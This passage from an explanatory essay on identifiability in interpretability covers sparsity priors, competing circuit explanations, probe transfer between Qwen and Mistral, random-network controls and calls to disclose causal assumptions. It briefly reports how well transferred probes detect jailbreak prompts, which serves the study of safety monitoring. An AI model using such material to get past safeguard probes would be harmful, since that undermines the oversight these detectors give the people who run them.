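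The sources can become identifiable if the researcher also records an **auxiliary variable**, such as the time or the experimental condition, that changes how the sources behave. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources both have a variance of 1 in the first condition, but the first source has a variance of 4 in the second. Rotating the sources by 45° gives two variables that are independent in the first condition. In the second, they have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they cannot be the independent sources. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero and the second condition would not have ruled out the rotated variables.

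Hyvärinen, Hiroaki Sasaki and Richard Turner proved in 2019 that auxiliary variables can identify sources that have been mixed nonlinearly, and Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues extended this to a common type of generative model in 2020. The theorems assume that the sources are independent within each condition, that the mixture preserves all information about them, and that the conditions differ enough. For n Gaussian sources that change only in variance, the 2020 theorem requires at least n + 1 conditions in which the variances change in sufficiently different ways, so two sources require at least three conditions.

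**Sparsity** can replace auxiliary variables. Yujia Zheng, Ignavier Ng and Kun Zhang proved in 2022 that nonlinearly mixed sources are identifiable, under some further conditions, if for every source there is a set of recorded variables that have only that source in common. For example, if source 1 affects sensors A and B, and source 2 affects sensors B and C, then A depends only on source 1 and C only on source 2. Rotating the sources would make all three sensors depend on both new sources, which raises the number of links from four to six. The condition fails if every sensor really depends on both sources.

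These assumptions are hard to check in a brain. Two hidden variables that influence each other are not independent, and a recording of a few neurons may not preserve all information about the hidden variables.

### When sparsity and low rank help

Knowing that a connection is absent is different from preferring explanations in which it is absent. Lappalainen and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps, using artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring diagram, without the connection strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a median correlation of 0.85. When 80% existed, the correlation was 0.38, because the diagram ruled out much less. When the copies were also given noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation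 was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity.

By itself, a preference for few connections can select the wrong circuit. For example, the connected and unconnected pairs of linear units from earlier sections can produce identical outputs, so a rule that picks the circuit with fewer connections would pick the unconnected pair even if the connected pair had produced the data.

There are also different kinds of simplicity. The line attractor and the feedforward chain can both hold a number in memory, and common preferences rank them differently. With 500 units, the simplest versions of the two circuits have these scores, where lower is better:

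| Preference | Line attractor | Feedforward chain |
|---|---|---|
| Few connections | 249,500 | 499 |
| Small sum of absolute weights | 500 | 499 |
| Small sum of squared weights | 1.002 | 499 |
| Low rank (sum of singular values) | 2 | 499 |

The singular values give the strengths of the separate channels through which the units communicate, and their sum is a common substitute for rank. If the recordings fit both the chain and the line attractor, minimising the number of connections would select the chain, while penalising squared weights or rank would select the line attractor. Penalising absolute weights would hardly distinguish them. Modellers often choose a penalty because it makes training more stable, and may not notice that it also favours one explanation of memory.

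Assuming that the weight matrix has low rank can be very helpful when the assumption is true. A weight matrix for 500 units has 250,000 entries, but one of rank 1 has only 999 independent numbers, so determining it can take far less data. But knowing the rank is not enough to determine whether the circuit sustains its own activity. A single connection from one unit to another forms a rank-1 matrix, and activity passes through it once. Two units that excite themselves and each other with weights of 0.5 also form a rank-1 matrix, but this circuit is a line attractor, which sustains its activity.

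A penalty on squared weights can also favour low rank, even when nobody intended it. In y = a·b·x, the smallest possible value of a² + b² for a given product k = a·b is 2|k|, so penalising the squared weights of this two-step pathway has the same effect as penalising the absolute size of its product. If the modeller minimises (k − k₀)² + a² + b², where k₀ is the true product, a pathway with a true product of 6 is estimated at 5, and one with a true product of 0.5 is estimated at 0. Removing weak pathways is useful if they are mostly noise, but it removes part of the mechanism if they are real.

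Modellers can find out which conclusions depend on a prior by removing it and refitting the model. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* did this for a prior based on measured synapse strengths. Ten models without the prior matched recorded activity about as well as the models with it. For example, their median similarity score for peak firing rates was 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the models with it.

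The prior changed the connections much more than the activity. With the prior, excitatory neurons in one part of the circuit (layers 2 and 3) connected more strongly if they preferred the same direction of motion. Without it, neurons that preferred similar orientations connected less strongly than others. The recorded activity could not have distinguished between these two wiring rules, so the evidence for the first comes from the synapse measurements.

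## Does it matter if several explanations fit?

Several explanations may still fit after researchers have used all available recordings, interventions and priors. Whether this matters depends partly on how they want to use an explanation.

On the **pragmatic** view, an explanation only has to predict what a system will do and help people control it. Joshi and colleagues mention methods that worked without any guarantee of a unique mechanism. Concepts extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters play better, and researchers made language models refuse requests by adding a vector to their activity.

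This view resembles constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science that Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. It holds that science aims for theories that are correct about everything observable, and that scientists can accept a theory without believing its claims about unobservable things. This is a higher standard than fitting the existing data, because it includes observable events that nobody has observed yet. Constructive empiricism also gives little reason to ignore the inside of an artificial neural network, because researchers can observe every activation.

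On the **realist** view, understanding a system requires knowing its actual mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one small network, and a realist could respond by asking for stricter tests. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so realism makes identifiability more important.

**Pluralists** hold that explanations at different levels need not compete. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe neurons, features, circuits and activity patterns across many units as compatible ways to study a computation. For example, a network can store a number and also pass activity along a chain. But a memory cannot depend entirely on a line attractor and entirely on a feedforward chain. These two explanations compete because they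 predict different results for the same experiment, such as cutting the feedback between units.

### Two explanations of a fire alarm

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small system with two explanations that fit equally well. The system copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. The output is 1 if either component is 1, so it always equals X. A circuit with only A gives the right output for every input, and so does a circuit with only B.

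Suppose the system is a fire alarm and X is 1 when there is smoke. Anna thinks the alarm works through A, and Ben thinks it works through B. Both have predicted its behaviour perfectly so far, but then a component gets stuck:

| Fault | Anna's prediction | Ben's prediction | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stuck at 0 | Always 0 | X | X |
| A stuck at 1 | Always 1 | X | Always 1 |
| B stuck at 0 | X | Always 0 | X |
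| B stuck at 1 | X | Always 1 | Always 1 |

If A gets stuck at 0, Anna will close the building because she expects the alarm to miss a fire. Ben will keep the building open, and the alarm will still work. If A gets stuck at 1, Ben will see no need for a repair, but the alarm will sound constantly, as Anna expects.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not help, because the two small circuits are equally simple and the correct explanation, which includes both components, is larger than either. Setting A or B and observing what happens identifies the correct explanation.

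A pragmatist can accept all this and reply that Anna and Ben should have tested their explanations under more conditions. That is reasonable, but it makes the pragmatic standard stricter, because an explanation must then fit more than the system's normal behaviour.

Equally accurate models can also disagree in ordinary use. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes how clinical models with similar average performance can give the same patient different risk estimates, so the choice of model could affect whether the patient is monitored, admitted to hospital or sent to intensive care. In a genetics example from *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), networks that all fit almost as well as the best one gave different probabilities for a hypothetical cross.

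Ambiguity does little practical harm if all the remaining explanations lead to the same action under every condition a user is likely to meet. Researchers can check this by comparing the explanations' predictions for those conditions.

### Connections that every fitting network needs

A more cautious approach is to assert only what all the fitting mechanisms share. If we know only that ab = 6, we can't determine a or b, but we know they have the same sign. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (Biswas and Fitzgerald, 2022) uses this idea to find connections that must exist in any network that produces a given set of responses.

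Their simplest example has two input neurons and one target neuron:

y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

The target responds with y = 1 when both inputs are 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1. It stays silent when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so w₁ − w₂ cannot be positive. The weights (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) all meet both conditions. The first connection can therefore be excitatory, absent or inhibitory, but the second is always excitatory, with a weight of at least 0.5.

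With a linear target neuron, the only solution would be (0.5, 0.5). The ReLU neuron allows more solutions because it is silent whether its total input is zero or strongly negative.

For larger networks, Biswas and Fitzgerald derived an exact condition for when a connection must exist and has only one possible sign. It assumes that the activity patterns of the input neurons are at right angles to one another and have length 1. The connection is then certain if the target's response y is greater than

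y_c = W·√((s² + u²)/(c² + s² + u²)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- y is the overall size of the target's responses, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares.
- W is the largest plausible size of the target's incoming weights, calculated in the same way.
- c measures how strongly the input neuron's activity correlates with the target's.
- s measures the input neuron's activity in patterns where, judging by that correlation, it should have helped to excite the target, but the target was silent.
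- u measures how much of the input neuron's possible influence the patterns left untested.

In the two-neuron example, scaling the patterns to length 1 gives y ≈ 0.71. For the second input, s and u are both zero, so y_c is zero and its connection is certain. For the first input, c² and s² are both 0.5, so y_c ≈ 0.71W. Its connection is certain only if W is below 1, in which case it must be excitatory.

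Biswas and Fitzgerald tested the theory on simulated networks with up to 100 inputs. The number of connections that the theory predicted with certainty grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, and each had the predicted sign. They also trained about 4,500 recurrent networks to approximately produce one set of responses, and found no exceptions to the noise-tolerant version of the condition. A linear theory sometimes predicted the wrong sign.

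The later paper *Tensor formalism for predicting synaptic connections with ensemble modeling or optimization* (Biswas, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to correlated patterns, which are more realistic. It also uses the method to predict whether a neuron will respond to a new stimulus, and applies it to whole-brain recordings from larval zebrafish. In one small example, the smallest weights that fit are (−1, 1), and the solution with the fewest connections is (−2, 0). These two solutions differ on whether the second connection exists, but the first connection is inhibitory in every solution.

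A connection is "certain" only within the assumed class of models. Biswas and Fitzgerald assume that researchers have recorded every relevant neuron, that activity has settled, and that the neurons behave like ReLU units. Hidden neurons can make a false connection look certain. For example, Qian and colleagues' one-unit student learned a self-connection from a feedforward chain, and every one-unit model that fit about as well would have had one too.

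### Final states of equivalent language models

Two language models with the same outputs must also share some internal structure. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove this for the last hidden state h, which a model multiplies by a matrix Λ to get a score for each possible next token. If two models give identical scores for every input, their final states satisfy

h′ = M·h,

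where M is an invertible matrix. The theorem requires final states of the same size that vary in every direction, and matrices Λ that preserve all the information in them. If the models also add a constant to each score, the states can differ by a constant shift as well.

A linear probe, a simple formula for estimating a property such as toxicity from a model's activity, therefore has an exact counterpart in the other model. But we learn little about the mechanism from this, because under these conditions the final state can be calculated directly from the scores, and two models could compute that state in completely different ways. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that earlier layers need not have the same exact relationship.

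They also show that models can share what a set of probes detects even when the rest of their activity differs. Suppose two probes read h₁ + h₂ and h₃ from a state with three entries. The states (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) both give readings of 3 and 0, so the method treats them as the same. If the probes in two models can produce the same set of readings, the parts of the states that the probes detect match after a linear change of coordinates.

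Real models do not have identical outputs, so Lee and Kondor tested whether the idea works approximately. They trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to Mistral-7B, using unlabelled text to align the two models' activity. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. The transferred probes scored 0.97 for sentiment, 0.93 for toxicity and 0.67 for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Probes transferred to a model with random weights scored 0.51, 0.58 and 0.52.

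The method deliberately ignores structure that the original probes do not cover. A probe for privacy violations, which was not in the original set, scored 0.68 on Mistral, compared with 0.93 when the researchers aligned the full states. They regard the lower score as a useful warning that the original probes did not cover the concept. They call it a "silent failure" when a concept outside the set's coverage still transfers well with full alignment. Since these transfers worked, the warning is that nothing assured their success in advance, and it does not mean that the models represent the concept differently.

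### Comparing explanations without stating them

Sun and Toneva developed a test of whether two networks share an explanation that does not require anyone to know what the explanation is. They start from the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, called congruity, has three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit for the task. The variants should still work in the same way as the original.
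2. Measure how well a linear formula converts one network's hidden activity into that of its own variant, and into that of the other network.
3. Repeat this many times in both directions, and count how often a network's own variant is the closer match.

If the networks share an explanation, their own variants should be closer only about half the time, which gives a congruity of 1. If their own variants are always closer, congruity is 0. If they are closer 75% of the time in both directions, congruity is 0.5.

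Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that detect duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so it reflected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

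They then tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this result is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one with more than ten times as many parameters.

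The evidence from the hand-written algorithms is stronger because their true explanations are known. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in architecture and training data as well as in their circuits, and any of these differences could make their activity less similar. Some pairs from different families also had unexpectedly high congruity, which Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain. Making the variants also requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, so if a network has several valid circuits, the result may depend on which one the researchers choose.

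### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. The paper argues that interpretability researchers risk similar mistakes. It recommends that they also run their methods on networks with random weights, to see whether they still get explanations.

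In one test, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activity of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But they also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the copies.

Even a random network turns different words into different activity, so a probe can learn which words tend to occur in positive reviews. The probe's success on BERT is therefore poor evidence that training taught BERT to represent sentiment, although BERT may still have information about sentiment.

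In another test, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The probes reached an R² of about 0.45 using only the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised the layers, the R² at the last layer was about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than this, so training the layers improved the estimates, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

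These controls can take little computation. To calculate a p-value, the researchers count how many random networks score at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of random networks plus 1. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Researchers cannot use this kind of control to choose between explanations that both describe something real. For example, Anna's and Ben's circuits could each perform better than a random network. The paper therefore proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would specify which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. They would then report how uncertain the result is and, if several explanations fit equally well, list them all.

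This combines parts of the pragmatic, realist and pluralist views. People can choose questions that suit their purposes, but the system determines which explanations answer them best. If some explanation answers every question exactly, dropping questions can add perfect explanations but never remove any. For the alarm, asking only about normal operation allows three circuits (A, B or both), while asking what happens when someone sets A or B leaves one. In a large network, researchers often do not know which extra questions would separate the explanations.

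### Should researchers have to state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to explain why their evidence supports one mechanism over others. A circuit study, for instance, often assumes that its interventions do not activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Under their proposal, a paper would have to:

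- state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim
- name the strategy that supports the claim
- list the assumptions in a numbered section
- test each main assumption, or explain what evidence would count against it
- discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

They borrow the idea from econometrics, where researchers still argue about causes but usually have each other's assumptions in front of them.

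Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers to show that the problem is common. None had a section on the assumptions needed for a causal claim, although six discussed them partly. Eight relied at least partly on a measure such as a circuit's accuracy without separating it from those assumptions. In a further check of 30 papers, between 19 and 26 relied fully on such a measure in this way, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements between the two people who classified the papers.

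The audit is weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu selected the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section either, but the classifiers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the main text. The two classifiers also agreed only slightly better than chance about whether papers disclosed their assumptions.

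Hu and colleagues focus on how researchers get from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They ask researchers to treat the choice of parts, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis. Researchers should then distinguish information that a network contains from information it uses, and a component that affects behaviour from one whose function they know. They should also work out how the components depend on one another, and look for features of the mechanism that stay the same across networks and conditions. At every step, they should consider how their measurement methods affect the answer.

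Experiments on mice show why the dependencies matter. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neural activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered. That side could have recovered on its own, or the other side could have restored it. When the researchers silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement, which suggests that each side can restore the other.

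Critics could object that much interpretability work is engineering and only needs to produce useful tools. Lin and Liu reply that their rules apply only to papers that make causal claims, so an engineer can describe a tool's performance without following them. This reply is fair for a tool used under the conditions in which it was tested. But someone who expects the tool to keep working after the network changes is relying on assumptions, whether or not the paper states them.

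Others may find formal requirements premature in a young field, especially for exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts studies that aim to generate hypotheses. But readers can easily come to accept an untested hypothesis as fact, so the exemption works only if authors clearly label their results as exploratory.

A required section could also become a formality. Authors might copy a standard list of assumptions or choose questions that favor their preferred explanation. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers check whether the assumptions are specific and testable, but they also offer templates, which could encourage copying. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues test whether following their proposals produces more reliable explanations. A study could test this by giving researchers networks with known mechanisms and comparing the conclusions of those who follow the proposals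 with the conclusions of those who do not.
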